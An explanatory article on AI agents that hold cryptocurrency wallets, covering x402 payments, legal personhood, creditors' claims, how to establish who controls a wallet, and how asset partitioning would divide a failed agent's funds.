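# AI agents that control their own money: ownership, debts, creditors and shutdown

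## Background: wallets, legal persons and pools of assets

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions without a person approving each one. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of an agent that plans a holiday. The agent splits the task into steps, searches for somewhere to stay, keeps to a budget and books the flights. To do this, it needs a way to pay. Many agents use a card or account that belongs to their user. Others hold cryptocurrency and can spend it directly on data, computing power or the services of other agents. These agents raise the harder questions about property and debt. An agent has a developer, who built the model or the agent software, and a deployer, who set the agent running and gave it its first funds. One firm may be both, and the deployer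 may be anonymous.

Older trading bots followed fixed rules. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes these agents as using language models to assess a situation and then act on it, though most work within limits that someone set beforehand, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted actions. Mistaken payments cannot be reversed.

### Keys, wallets and tokens

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, with no bank in charge of it. On Ethereum, one of the largest, an ordinary account starts with a private key, a secret number 64 hexadecimal characters long. Software computes a public key from the private key, and from the public key an address to which anyone can send tokens. A stranger who sees the public key cannot work out the private key from it. To move tokens, the holder signs a transfer with the private key, and every computer on the network can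 check the signature without seeing that key. The tokens stay on the ledger throughout. *Ethereum accounts*, the project's introduction for programmers, therefore states, "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys".

A wallet is software that holds private keys and signs transfers with them. It contains no coins. Because a key is only a number, two people can hold the same one, or a person and a program can, and the ledger does not show which.

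Ethereum also has accounts that are controlled by code and have no private key. The code is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that can hold tokens and send them when its conditions are met. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) argues for agents as economic peers of humans and gives a simple example. One agent hires another to run a computation and deposits the fee in a smart contract. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract checks the proof and pays the second agent. Xu says the contract replaces the court here. That is reasonable when a program can check every term of the agreement, but it doesn't help a stranger whose server the agent has crashed, because the stranger never made an agreement and no contract holds a deposit for them.

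The prices of ether and bitcoin swing too much for routine purchases, so agents mostly pay in stablecoins. US law defines a payment stablecoin as a digital token that is meant for payments and that its holder can redeem for a fixed sum, such as one dollar (Congressional Research Service, *Stablecoin Legislation*, 2026). Agents usually use USDC, which the company Circle issues.

A stablecoin can be frozen if its issuer has kept the power to block an address. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, write that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen", which is roughly right for bitcoin or ether on the ledger itself but not for such stablecoins. The definition of a "lawful order" in the U.S. GENIUS Act (*119th Congress Public Law 27*) relies on this power, since the order must require a person to "seize, freeze, burn, or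 prevent the transfer" of stablecoins that person issued. According to Latham & Watkins' *GENIUS Act of 2025 Stablecoin Legislation Adopted*, the Act became law on 18 July 2025 and takes effect within 18 months, by January 2027.

### One payment from start to finish

The most widely deployed protocol for agents' payments is x402, named after a long-dormant web status code, 402, "Payment Required". Circle describes it as a negotiation protocol rather than a payment system. It specifies how a server states a price and how a client shows it has paid. Suppose an agent is comparing freight rates and needs a figure from a database that charges a tenth of a cent per query. Coinbase's *How x402 Works* sets out the flow in eleven steps, which reduce to six.

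1. The agent requests the figure. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the price, the token and the network.
2. The agent's software decides that the figure is worth the price, and its wallet drafts a transfer authorisation. Under Ethereum's *ERC-3009*, the technical standard for these, the authorisation has six fields: the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount, the times at which it becomes valid and expires, and a one-time number that prevents anyone from using it twice.
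3. The wallet signs the authorisation with the private key. Base's *x402 payments*, a guide from the network on which much of this traffic runs, remarks at this point: "No human approval needed."
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached. The server usually passes it to a facilitator, an outside service that checks the signature and the terms.
5. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee, so the agent needs no ether of its own. The USDC contract verifies the signature, moves the tenth of a cent and records that the authorisation is spent.
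6. The server delivers the figure, seconds after the first request.

Nobody in this sequence asked who the payer was, and the ledger can't be used to find out later. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the exchange between agent and server happens off the blockchain, and that the record left on it is indistinguishable from any other USDC transfer of the same technical type.

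Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over 280 days to June 2026, worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. About 85 per cent of the payments went from a wallet to itself, round a closed loop, or between wallets with a common funder or some other sign of a link. Only about $188,000 could be shown to have reached a service that the researchers could name, and at most $20.3 million could be independent trade. The number of payments is therefore poor evidence of a busy economy of agents. For a claimant, the more useful finding is that "nothing on-chain marks who controls a payment", which made the payments hard to sort. A thousand wallets with one source of funds could be either one operator paying itself or a thousand customers of a company that manages wallets for other people's agents.

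### Legal persons, and why software is not one

A legal person is a human or entity that the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The Law Commission describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, which varies from one kind of legal person to another. A company, for example, can own land and owe tax but lacks some of the rights of a human being. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand also have a form of legal personality. In each case, a legal system chose to confer it.

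No such choice has been made for AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English private law applies to new technology, started from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) summarises the Taskforce's reasoning that responsibility must therefore fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use these systems.

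Some American states have gone further and barred legal personhood for AI by statute. The Utah Legislature (2024) prohibited governmental entities from granting or recognising it. The statute defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of an individual and those of "a person other than an individual", so the bar covers company-like as well as human-like status. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) dates Idaho's law to 2022 and North Dakota's to 2023, and reports that Oklahoma's House passed a bill on the subject by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Sources disagree about Tennessee. AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) records that the governor signed an exclusion that April, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts Tennessee among four states with such laws, but The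 Regulatory Review still listed the bill as pending in late June.

An agent can still pay for freight data. Banks ask new customers for a passport or a company registration, which software doesn't have, but a blockchain requires a valid signature, which software can produce with a private key. *Ethereum accounts* says that an ordinary account is "controlled by anyone with the private keys", and "anyone" here has to include programs.

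The ability to sign transactions does not by itself make an agent the owner of the tokens it controls. Signing requires only access to the private key, whereas courts decide ownership by applying rules about persons and property. A burglar who copies a key can empty the account, and the network will process the transfer like any other, but the burglar does not own the tokens. Ownership is harder to settle for an agent because there may be no equivalent of the burglar's victim, who has a better claim. Once an agent has spent its first funds and earned more, there may be a deployer with a strong claim, a deployer who disowns the agent and its money, or nobody whom anyone can find.

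### Creditors, insolvency and the walls around a company

A creditor is someone to whom another person, the debtor, owes money. Creditors differ in how they came to be owed money and in what they can take if the debtor does not pay. An ordinary company is the clearest example of these differences.

Suppose Ana owns all the shares in a bakery company. A bank has lent the company $60,000 and taken its ovens as security. The bank is a secured creditor, which means it has a claim on particular assets and is paid from their value before anyone else. A miller delivered $20,000 of flour on credit. The miller is a contract creditor, who chose to deal with the bakery and could have demanded cash, a higher price or a guarantee from Ana. A customer who became seriously ill from a contaminated loaf has won a judgment for $100,000. The customer's claim is a tort, a wrong that does not depend on any agreement.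 The typical tort creditor had no chance to bargain over the risk or check whether the company could pay. A pedestrian hit by the bakery's van would be a clearer example, because the customer at least bought something from the bakery. Claims about AI can be divided in the same way. According to Freshfields' account of the UK statement, contract will generally decide who bears a loss among firms in an AI supply chain. Where no relevant contract exists, the claim will often be in negligence, the most common tort.

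Now the bakery fails, with ovens worth $50,000, other assets worth $30,000 and debts of $180,000. Without insolvency law, the fastest creditors would take the assets and leave nothing for the slowest. Insolvency law instead puts all the claims into a single proceeding. Individual collection generally halts, and a court-supervised officer gathers the assets, can sometimes reverse recent payments that favoured one creditor, and distributes the proceeds in an order set by law. Leaving aside the officer's costs and the wages and taxes that many countries rank near the front, the bank takes the $50,000 from the ovens and joins the other creditors for the $10,000 it is still owed. The remaining $30,000 is shared among $130,000 of claims, which comes to about 23 cents on the dollar. The miller receives about $4,600 and the injured customer about $23,000.

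Legislatures can change the order in which creditors are paid. Under the GENIUS Act, if a stablecoin issuer fails and its reserves fall short, the coin holders' claim for the shortfall ranks above all others, even the costs of the insolvency proceeding, according to Greenberg Traurig's *GENIUS Act Enacted Establishing a Regulatory Framework for Payment Stablecoins*. It may be unclear who counts as the holder when only a piece of software has the key.

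Two further rules determine which assets are available to creditors. One is limited liability, which stops a company's creditors from taking its owners' other assets. The sick customer cannot take Ana's house to cover the missing $77,000, and Ana loses only what she put into the business.

Entity shielding works in the opposite direction. It keeps the owners' personal creditors away from the company's assets, or ranks them behind the company's own creditors. If Ana defaults on a personal loan, her lender can pursue her shares, but the bank, the miller and the customer have first claim on the ovens and the cash in the till.

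The two rules split what would have been one pool of property into two, which legal scholars call asset partitioning. The Law Commission notes that limited liability has been described as a "privilege", which comes with safeguards for creditors. An English company must register, name its directors and the people with significant control over it, and file annual accounts. The miller can look all of this up before sending the flour. A seller who deals with a blockchain address has no such register to check.

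Suppose an AI agent has a wallet but no company behind it. It buys computing power on credit, damages a stranger's files, and keeps signing payments while the claimants look for someone to sue. Insolvency proceedings need a debtor, and a wallet is neither a person nor a company. If the software holds the key and the law recognises no owner, it is unclear who pays the claims, who gets paid, and who can stop the agent.

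A claimant first has to establish who controls the wallet, and then whether its contents form a separate pool of assets or belong to somebody. The claimant must then find a person who answers for the debts. The nearest precedents are the lawsuits over decentralised autonomous organisations, groups that govern pooled blockchain assets through token votes and software. A judgment is of little use until someone freezes and recovers the funds, and if the funds can't cover every debt, the creditors have to be ranked. If the agent operates through a company, a court may have to decide whether to look past the company to the people behind it. Legislators also have to consider whether any of the new legal forms for AI-run entities would work better, and whether giving an agent legal capacity makes it easier or harder to stop.

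## Working out who controls the wallet

The stranger whose files the agent damaged has the wallet's address, its balance and a list of transfers, but doesn't know who controls it. They need to find out who has factual control, which is the practical power to move the tokens, stop them from moving, or change the agent's instructions. Different people may hold these powers. For example, a deployer who cannot sign a transfer may still be able to switch off the server.

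Identifying who has factual control of a wallet shows whom a court order could usefully bind. Factual control differs from ownership, since a thief with a copied key has it too. It also differs from the legal "control" that commercial law uses to rank lenders with claims on digital assets.

### Five ways to hold an agent's money

The arrangements below run from the most human control to the least.

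| Arrangement | Who can spend | Who can stop the spending | Where to find the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account at a custodian, with spending limits | The custodian, when the agent or customer asks | The custodian, or the customer by lowering the limit | Terms of service, customer records, request logs |
| Wallet that needs several signatures | Any group of signers that meets the threshold | Enough signers to block the threshold | The wallet's code, and proof of who holds each key |
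| Programmable account | The owner freely, the agent within its permissions | The owner, by revoking the permissions | Permissions recorded on the blockchain |
| Key in sealed hardware | The program inside the hardware | Whoever runs the machine or can update the program | Hardware attestation, hosting bills, update history |
| Contract that nobody can change | Anyone who meets the contract's conditions | Nobody through the contract itself | The contract's code |

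A custodian is a company that holds the private key for its customers. The agent sends a request, and the custodian checks it against the limit and signs. Many wallets also wait for a person to approve each payment. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* identified this in May 2026 as a main obstacle to agents paying on their own. Ling and colleagues found that unrelated customers of one platform can look like a single operator on the ledger, which makes the ledger a poor guide to custodial accounts. Only the platform's own records connect an address to a customer. Its terms of service should show whether it may refuse or suspend payments, and its logs should show any cases where it has done so.

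Control of a multi-signature wallet depends more on who holds the keys than on how many there are. Suppose a wallet needs two signatures out of three, and the agent, the deployer and the deployer's lawyer hold one key each. The agent can't spend alone, but the deployer and the lawyer can spend without the agent. If the agent's server stores two of the keys, whoever controls the server can spend alone. The blockchain shows the signers' addresses, but identifying the signers takes other evidence. Some systems instead split a single key between several devices that jointly produce one ordinary signature, so the blockchain doesn't show that control is shared.

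Programmable accounts leave better records. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ethereum moved from accounts controlled by a single key with full power to accounts that run code and can check each transaction against a policy. For example, an owner can give the agent a temporary key that expires on Friday and limits spending to $50 a day. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the two technologies, adds circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast. If the account's code enforces these rules, anyone can read them on the blockchain, but a limit written only into the agent's own software doesn't appear there.

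These records are easy to misread. Under a change to Ethereum called EIP-7702, an ordinary single-key account can also adopt code, but the original key keeps its full power. Any limits in the code then bind the agent but not the person who holds that key. The payer in a transaction is the address that signed the authorisation, but the ledger often shows an outside service as the sender because that service submitted the transaction, as the facilitator does in an x402 payment.

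Sealed hardware, or a trusted execution environment, is a part of a chip that runs a program in isolation and keeps the program's secrets hidden from the rest of the machine. If the program creates its private key inside it, the deployer cannot read the key. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the running code by its hash, a short fingerprint. A sound attestation is good evidence that the deployer has no copy of the key. Allen and colleagues note that one must still trust that the maker built the hardware as promised and kept no copy of the key, and that nobody has broken the hardware. Whoever checks the attestation must also know which code the hash identifies, which is difficult if the code is secret.

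A more important gap for a court is that an attestation identifies the code but not who gives it instructions. If the sealed program fetches its instructions from the deployer's server, the deployer directs the spending without ever seeing the key. Whoever rents the machine also has some control, because they can stop paying for it.

The last arrangement puts the funds in a smart contract with no administrator. The claim that nobody can change a contract needs checking, because many contracts give one address the power to pause them or replace their code. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a tracking site, examined who controls 502 vaults, which are contracts that pool deposits. It found that a single key, with no guardian to check it, controlled 105 of them, holding $1.80 billion. Most of those vaults may have nothing to do with AI agents, but the figure is a reason not to take "decentralised"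 at face value. Stablecoins held in a contract with no administrator can still be frozen. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, the two largest issuers, freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests. Agents that nobody can shut down raise further problems, discussed later under shutdown.

### Following the money to a person

When no custodian or deployer comes forward, transfers may show which wallets act together. Ling and colleagues traced one operator, lnpay, whose funder gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 USDC each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one collecting address and none to an outside seller. About 98 per cent of the $415,765 collected went back to the funder. A common funder alone would prove little, but the returned money is stronger evidence because no ordinary sale sends the seller's takings back to whoever funded the buyer. Even so, the researchers decline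 to say that one entity controls such a cluster.

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an analysis by a blockchain data firm, ran into the same limit. Twenty wallets relayed nine in ten of the payments it counted on Base, and one address had funded all twenty in identical instalments. Bitquery concluded that the wallets were a single system but could not work out whose it was. The address publicly labelled as Coinbase's x402 facilitator had settled nothing on Base in that period. Scammers had also sent counterfeit tokens to the twenty wallets from lookalike addresses, which made it look as if other people had funded them. A claimant who relies on labels, or compares only the first and last characters of an address, may sue the wrong person.

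Registers of agents are so far weak evidence of who controls a wallet. An Ethereum standard called ERC-8004 lets people list an agent and declare who owns it. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, points out that these declarations are voluntary and unverified, and that most participants make none. ASPERN had read nearly 1.7 million registrations by late 2026. Of the 39,843 addresses it had recorded making a payment, it could match 584 (about 1.5 per cent) to a named agent.

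Sellers may eventually hold better records of who controls a wallet than the registers do. For now, a website that receives a request from an agent can't tell which user the agent represents or whether that user approved the spending, according to *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026). Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, within about two weeks of its launch in September 2026, and complained that Muse did not identify itself as an AI. The identity company Proof has proposed a protocol, x401, that lets a site demand evidence of the person behind an agent, checked against a government ID. If sites adopt it, a claimant could ask the seller for a name that the ledger doesn't contain.

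### How agents earn and pay

Most agents start with somebody else's money. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis showing that new wallets start paying much sooner than they used to. In late 2025 the median gap between the first deposit and the first payment was 73 days, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was only 18 minutes. About 90 per cent of the active wallets that qualified for the comparison received another deposit within 30 days, which Chainalysis takes as a sign of continuing work. Repeated deposits are also useful to a claimant, because someone who keeps topping up a wallet probably knows what it is for, and may have bought the USDC from an exchange that checked their identity.

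The purchases are small. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, by a16z crypto, an investor in the field, mentions web scraping at a cent per query, browser sessions and image generation. Agents can earn money by selling similar services, though few addresses earn much. Bitquery found that the median seller on Base took $2.50 in August 2026, and that fewer than 6 per cent of July's sellers made any sale in August. These sellers include human businesses and abandoned experiments, so the figures don't isolate agents' income, but they make it unlikely that many agents cover their costs from their own earnings.

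Coinbase supplies much of the technology, including the x402 payment protocol, which it introduced in May 2025. A foundation with 40 members, including Visa and Google, has overseen the protocol since July 2026. *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*, by Roy, lists two related products: Base MCP, which connects AI models to the Base network, and Agentic.market, a marketplace for services that charge through x402. According to the news site TFTC, Coinbase reported 165 million transactions, about 69,000 active agents and $50 million in payments when it launched the marketplace in April 2026.

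A count from the same month is less than a third as large by value. Visa's *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up* puts x402 at $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions up to 21 April 2026, after the data firm Artemis removed activity it identified as tests or wash trading (trading with oneself to inflate the numbers). It summarises a report that Visa funded and wrote with Artemis, and that came out in mid-July, as The Block's *Visa says stablecoins will power micro-commerce in AI agentic economy* (2026) records. The summary gives the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its own totals work out at about 14 cents. Nobody outside Artemis can repeat the adjustment because Artemis keeps its filter secret so that projects can't evade it, as Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* explains. The same source reports that the filter classed an average of 64 per cent of transactions as gamed between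 November 2025 and February 2026. A later Visa and Artemis figure, in The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*, attributes about 90 per cent of the adjusted spending to roughly 4,000 wallets.

Removing churn still leaves payments from ordinary scripts, which can use x402 just as AI agents do. Hodge started with $52.7 million in settlements on three blockchains since May 2025, then removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. A loose test counted a payer as an agent if its payments were small and varied in price. A strict test also required months of activity, and either a public registration or more than one seller. About $150,000 (0.6 per cent of the screened money) passed the strict test, and about $1.9 million (7.5 per cent) passed the loose one. Both tests would misclassify an agent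 that buys one service at one price all day as a script. The true share could therefore be higher, but Hodge's range is a better starting point than any of the totals.

Bitquery's much larger figure of $2.6 billion for August 2026 covers every payment that used the same kind of signed authorisation, whatever its purpose. One contract that moves USDC between blockchains accounts for 88 per cent of it. Two repeating loops make up 83 per cent of the tiny payments that Bitquery attributes to agents. In one loop, a single wallet on Base had paid the same address about three times a second for 52 days.

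The numbers are no firmer for Virtuals, a platform where people launch agents and the agents can hire one another. *OKX Ventures Maps AI Agent Economy as x402 Transactions Crater 92%* (Kim, 2026) puts the platform's "aGDP", its measure of what its agents produce, at $479 million. ASPERN counts 413,569 jobs between agents on Base under a protocol called ACP, apparently the Virtuals one, and $1.0 million settled between agents in all. The two dollar figures measure different things, and a creditor should care more about the $1.0 million because it counts money that agents actually paid one another. In any single case, the useful figure is the even smaller amount that the wallet received from people with no link to its deployer.

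### How independent were the best-known agents?

Andon Market is a gift shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Its website calls it the city's first "AI-owned boutique" and attributes a slogan to "Luna, Owner". Luna is an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna's title does not match the arrangements behind the shop. According to *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, who founded the company Andon Labs, signed a three-year lease, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card. Andon Labs says it formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

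Luna makes real decisions. It handles stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's site in Luna's voice, lists its access to the bank account, purchasing, email and hiring. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* says that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed and hired people, made mistakes with their schedules and placed large orders the shop didn't need. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compares Luna to a chief executive, which seems about right, because a chief executive can commit a company's money but can also be dismissed. The bank can block Luna's card, and Andon Labs can presumably cancel it or replace the model. An unpaid candle supplier can look into who rents the shop, who holds the bank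 account and who employs the staff, all of whom are people or companies.

Truth Terminal was better known for its independence but had less power over money. Andy Ayrey built it in 2024 as a chatbot that posted on the social network X. That July the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin after an exchange of posts. In October an anonymous person created a token called GOAT, the bot promoted it, and admirers sent tokens to a wallet associated with the bot. The tokens were soon worth more than $1 million on paper, and news reports called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire. By Ayrey's account, however, he screened the posts and looked after the wallet. The bot could move the price of GOAT by writing about it, but could not sign a transfer. Under the test of factual control, Ayrey therefore controlled the wallet, regardless of who owned the money or what he intended to do with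 it.

Control of an agent's wallet can pass to someone nobody chose, as happened with aixbt, an agent launched through Virtuals that comments on crypto markets and had its own wallet. In March 2025 it sent about 55 ether, then worth roughly $106,000, to an outsider. Its maintainer, who uses the name rxbt, said an intruder had broken into the operators' dashboard and queued two replies that triggered the payment. At first it had looked as though someone had talked the model into paying. The theft appears on the ledger as a validly signed transfer like any other, so identifying who ordered it would require the access logs. The operators then replaced the keys, moved servers and suspended access to the dashboard, which showed that they could redirect or halt the agent whenever they chose.

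### A checklist for classing the agent

A fully automatic agent may still have an owner who can revoke its key in a minute. Xia and colleagues grade agents as assistive, semi-automatic or automatic by how much they do alone, so an agent's grade does not establish who controls the money. The questions below do so more reliably.

1. What is the relevant date? Keys and permissions change, so the evidence has to cover the moment of the disputed payment. For a freezing order, the position today matters as well.
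2. Who could sign? Include the custodian, every co-signer, the holder of any original or backup key, and anyone with access to the server where the key sits.
3. Who could stop a payment or revoke the agent's permissions? A stablecoin issuer belongs on this list, but its power to freeze tokens does not let it direct the agent.
4. Who could change the agent's instructions, model or code? Look for dashboards, update keys and the account that pays for the server.
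5. What did the agent decide for itself? Compare the payment with the deployer's instructions, and see whether the agent chose the payee, the price and the purpose.
6. Who supplied the money, and where did any surplus go?

The agent is a tool with a budget if an identifiable person set its task and spending cap, could withdraw both, and left it only routine choices, such as which of several approved databases to query. It is a delegate if it chose what to buy and from whom, while someone could still revoke or redirect it. Luna is a delegate, and so was aixbt. Truth Terminal is not even a tool with a budget, because Ayrey did the spending.

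An agent counts as software no one can direct only if the answer to the second and fourth questions is "nobody" and the answer to the third is either "nobody" or "only a stablecoin issuer". A deployer who claims this should have to produce the attestation, the contract's code and an account of what happened to every key and update power. A deployer's statement that the key is lost is weak evidence, particularly if the wallet has received deposits since. Failing to find the deployer is not enough either, because an anonymous deployer who still holds the key has as much control as a named one.

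## Testing whether the wallet is a separate pool of assets

Once a claimant knows who controls the wallet, they need to know which debts can be collected from it. The deployer may also owe money on a personal loan and a credit card. If the tokens are the deployer's property, those lenders can claim them alongside the firm that sold the agent its computing power. But if the law treats the wallet as a separate pool of assets, the agent's suppliers are paid from it first. In the example below, a supplier recovers more than twice as much when the wallet is treated as a separate pool.

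Without a company, trust, partnership or other recognised arrangement around the agent, the starting point is that the wallet and its owner's other assets form a single pool. Anyone who claims the wallet is separate has to identify what separates it. This is usually a rule of law, but some scholars argue that software can provide much of the separation.

### Two shields

The standard account, *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 2000), argues that the law of companies, partnerships and trusts provides a pattern of creditors' rights that people could not arrange through ordinary contracts. A firm needs someone with authority to make commitments on its behalf, and assets that creditors can take if it breaks them. For a person trading alone, those assets are everything the person owns. A legal entity has its own pool of assets, on which the firm's creditors have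 first claim.

The partition can run in two directions, as it did for Ana's bakery. Entity shielding protects the firm's assets from the owners' personal creditors, and limited liability protects the owners' personal assets from the firm's creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman called the first "affirmative" asset partitioning and the second "defensive". The term "entity shielding" comes from *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2006), which traces both shields from ancient Rome to the modern United States. Both works treat entity shielding as the more important of the two, although most people think of limited liability as the point of a company. Firms have prospered without limited liability, but almost no significant modern business lacks entity shielding.

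Entity shielding comes in three strengths. The weak form, found in the general partnership, only requires that the firm's creditors be paid from the firm's assets before the owners' personal creditors. A personal creditor may still be able to force the firm to liquidate to reach an owner's share. The strong form, found in the business corporation, also prevents an owner or an owner's personal creditor, acting alone, from forcing liquidation or withdrawing a share of the assets. Under the complete form, which covers charities and some trusts, the beneficiaries' personal creditors have no claim on the assets.

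Protection against liquidation matters most when a business is worth more running than broken up. Suppose an agent that sells translations has three human backers, and one goes bankrupt when the agent has paid for computing in advance and has dozens of jobs half finished. If that backer's bank could withdraw a third of the funds at once, the agent would default on the jobs and the other backers would lose money too. The bank could also use the threat of withdrawal to get more than its claim is worth. Under strong shielding, the bank can only take over the backer's stake and wait. The protection does less for a firm with one owner, since a creditor who takes all the shares can vote to wind the firm up.

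### What creditors gain, and what it costs

Hansmann and colleagues explain the benefit of entity shielding through an imaginary merchant in medieval Florence who is a partner in a local cloth firm, a trading firm in Bruges and a bank in Rome. A wool supplier in Florence knows the cloth business well. Without entity shielding, if the Bruges firm failed, its creditors could claim the merchant's share of the cloth firm on equal terms with the supplier. The supplier would therefore have to investigate all three businesses or charge more for credit. With entity shielding, each creditor can concentrate on the business it understands. Insolvency also becomes cheaper, because a court in Rome can pay the bank's creditors without first valuing everything the merchant owns elsewhere.

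A firm selling computing power to an AI agent has one advantage over the wool supplier, because it can read the wallet's balance on the ledger at any moment. But the ledger doesn't list the agent's unpaid bills, the deployer's personal loans or the debts of the deployer's other agents. If creditors can collect all of these debts from a single pool of assets, a full wallet is poor evidence that the agent can pay next month. The firm can avoid this problem by requiring payment with each request, as under x402, but then the agent gets no credit.

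Separate pools also create opportunities for abuse. A debtor can borrow against assets in one pool, move them to another and borrow against them again. Hansmann and colleagues think this danger is greatest when a firm has a single owner, because no co-owner has a reason to object. The benefit of separation is also smaller for such a firm, since without it a creditor would have only one other person's finances to check. A deployer acting alone can also move tokens between wallets in seconds. The economic case for a separate pool is therefore weaker for such a deployer's agent than for a company with a thousand shareholders.

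The case for treating each wallet as a separate pool is stronger if one deployer runs several unrelated agents. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a company that owns both hotels and oil fields. If the company puts each business in its own subsidiary, the hotels' linen supplier doesn't have to study the oil market. But each smaller pool is more likely to fail, because it cannot draw on the others in a bad month.

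### Why a contract cannot do the same job

A deployer might try to create entity shielding by promising the agent's suppliers first claim on the wallet. That contract binds the deployer but not the deployer's bank, which can already claim against everything the deployer owns. Every personal creditor, present and future, would have to agree to be paid from the wallet only after the suppliers. Negotiating that agreement with each lender, landlord and card issuer would cost far more than it was worth.

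The more serious difficulty is that a deployer who is short of money can cheat by leaving the waiver out to get a better personal loan. The suppliers have no practical way to check, and if they find out, their only claim is against a deployer who by then may be insolvent. The temptation grows when there are several owners, because the owner who leaves out a waiver gets the cheaper loan while all the owners share the damage to the firm's credit. Organisational law solves the problem by imposing the term on personal creditors whether they agree or not.

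Limited liability is much easier to write into a contract. The agent already deals with each supplier, so its standard order can say that the supplier will seek payment only from the wallet. Hansmann and Kraakman note that England had nearly a thousand joint stock companies by 1844, though their members had no statutory limit on their liability before 1855. Many of these companies tried to create a limit by contract. The courts eventually accepted a clause in the company's contracts with its creditors, but a clause in the company's founding deed did not bind creditors even if they knew about it. By analogy, an agent that puts "wallet funds only" in every order has a better argument than one that puts it in a public profile. Neither statement binds a stranger whose files the agent damages.

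*Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (Ricks, 2017) disputes the theory, while describing it as dominant among scholars of business law. Other critics, including the legal scholar Margaret Blair, emphasise how the corporation stopped its owners from withdrawing their investments. Hansmann and colleagues agree that this was important, but reply that owners could largely achieve it by agreement among themselves, whereas they could not bind their personal creditors that way. The distinction matters for wallets because software is much better at locking money in than at ranking the people who have claims on it.

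### The $400,000 wallet under four rules

An agent's wallet holds $400,000. The agent has run up $200,000 of debt to a lender with a valid security interest in the wallet, and $750,000 to unsecured creditors. Its deployer has $250,000 of other assets and $500,000 of unsecured personal debts. Both the agent and the deployer have stopped paying.

The secured lender takes its $200,000 first under every rule, leaving $200,000 in the wallet and $450,000 in all. The calculations ignore legal costs and assume that creditors of equal rank share in proportion to what they are still owed. They also assume that the deployer is liable for the agent's debts unless limited liability applies.

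With one pool, the remaining $450,000 meets claims of $750,000 and $500,000. Dividing $450,000 by $1,250,000 gives every creditor 36 cents on the dollar.

With both shields, each group of creditors has its own fund. The agent's unsecured creditors share $200,000 against $750,000 of claims and receive 26.7 cents on the dollar. The deployer's personal creditors share $250,000 against $500,000 of claims and receive 50 cents on the dollar.

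With entity shielding only, the agent's creditors take the $200,000 in the wallet and are still owed $550,000. They can claim that from the deployer, on equal terms with the personal creditors. The deployer therefore has $250,000 to cover $1,050,000 of claims, which is 23.8 cents on the dollar. The agent's creditors collect another $130,952, for a total of $330,952, or 44.1 cents on the dollar. The personal creditors get only 23.8 cents.

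With limited liability only, the agent's creditors cannot reach the deployer's other assets, but the deployer's personal creditors can reach the wallet. The personal creditors first take all $250,000 of the other assets and are still owed $250,000. They then share the $200,000 in the wallet with the agent's creditors, who are owed $750,000. The wallet covers 20 cents on the dollar of these claims, so the agent's creditors receive $150,000 and the personal creditors $50,000. This brings the personal creditors' total to $300,000, or 60 cents on the dollar.

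| Rule | Agent's unsecured creditors, per dollar | Deployer's personal creditors, per dollar | Closest legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool | 36.0 cents | 36.0 cents | Person trading alone |
| Both shields | 26.7 cents | 50.0 cents | Company |
| Entity shielding only | 44.1 cents | 23.8 cents | Modern US general partnership |
| Limited liability only | 20.0 cents | 60.0 cents | Roman *peculium* |

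The two groups share $450,000 in every row, so in this example the rules only change how much each group gets. Any gain in efficiency has to come earlier, from cheaper credit. Once the money has run out, the agent's suppliers have a reason to argue that there was a partnership, and the deployer's bank has a reason to argue that there wasn't.

A deployer acting alone can't get the partnership result by default, because a partnership needs at least two people. Hansmann and Kraakman note that a sole owner can come close by forming a company and personally guaranteeing its most important debts. Creditors without a guarantee could claim only the company's assets.

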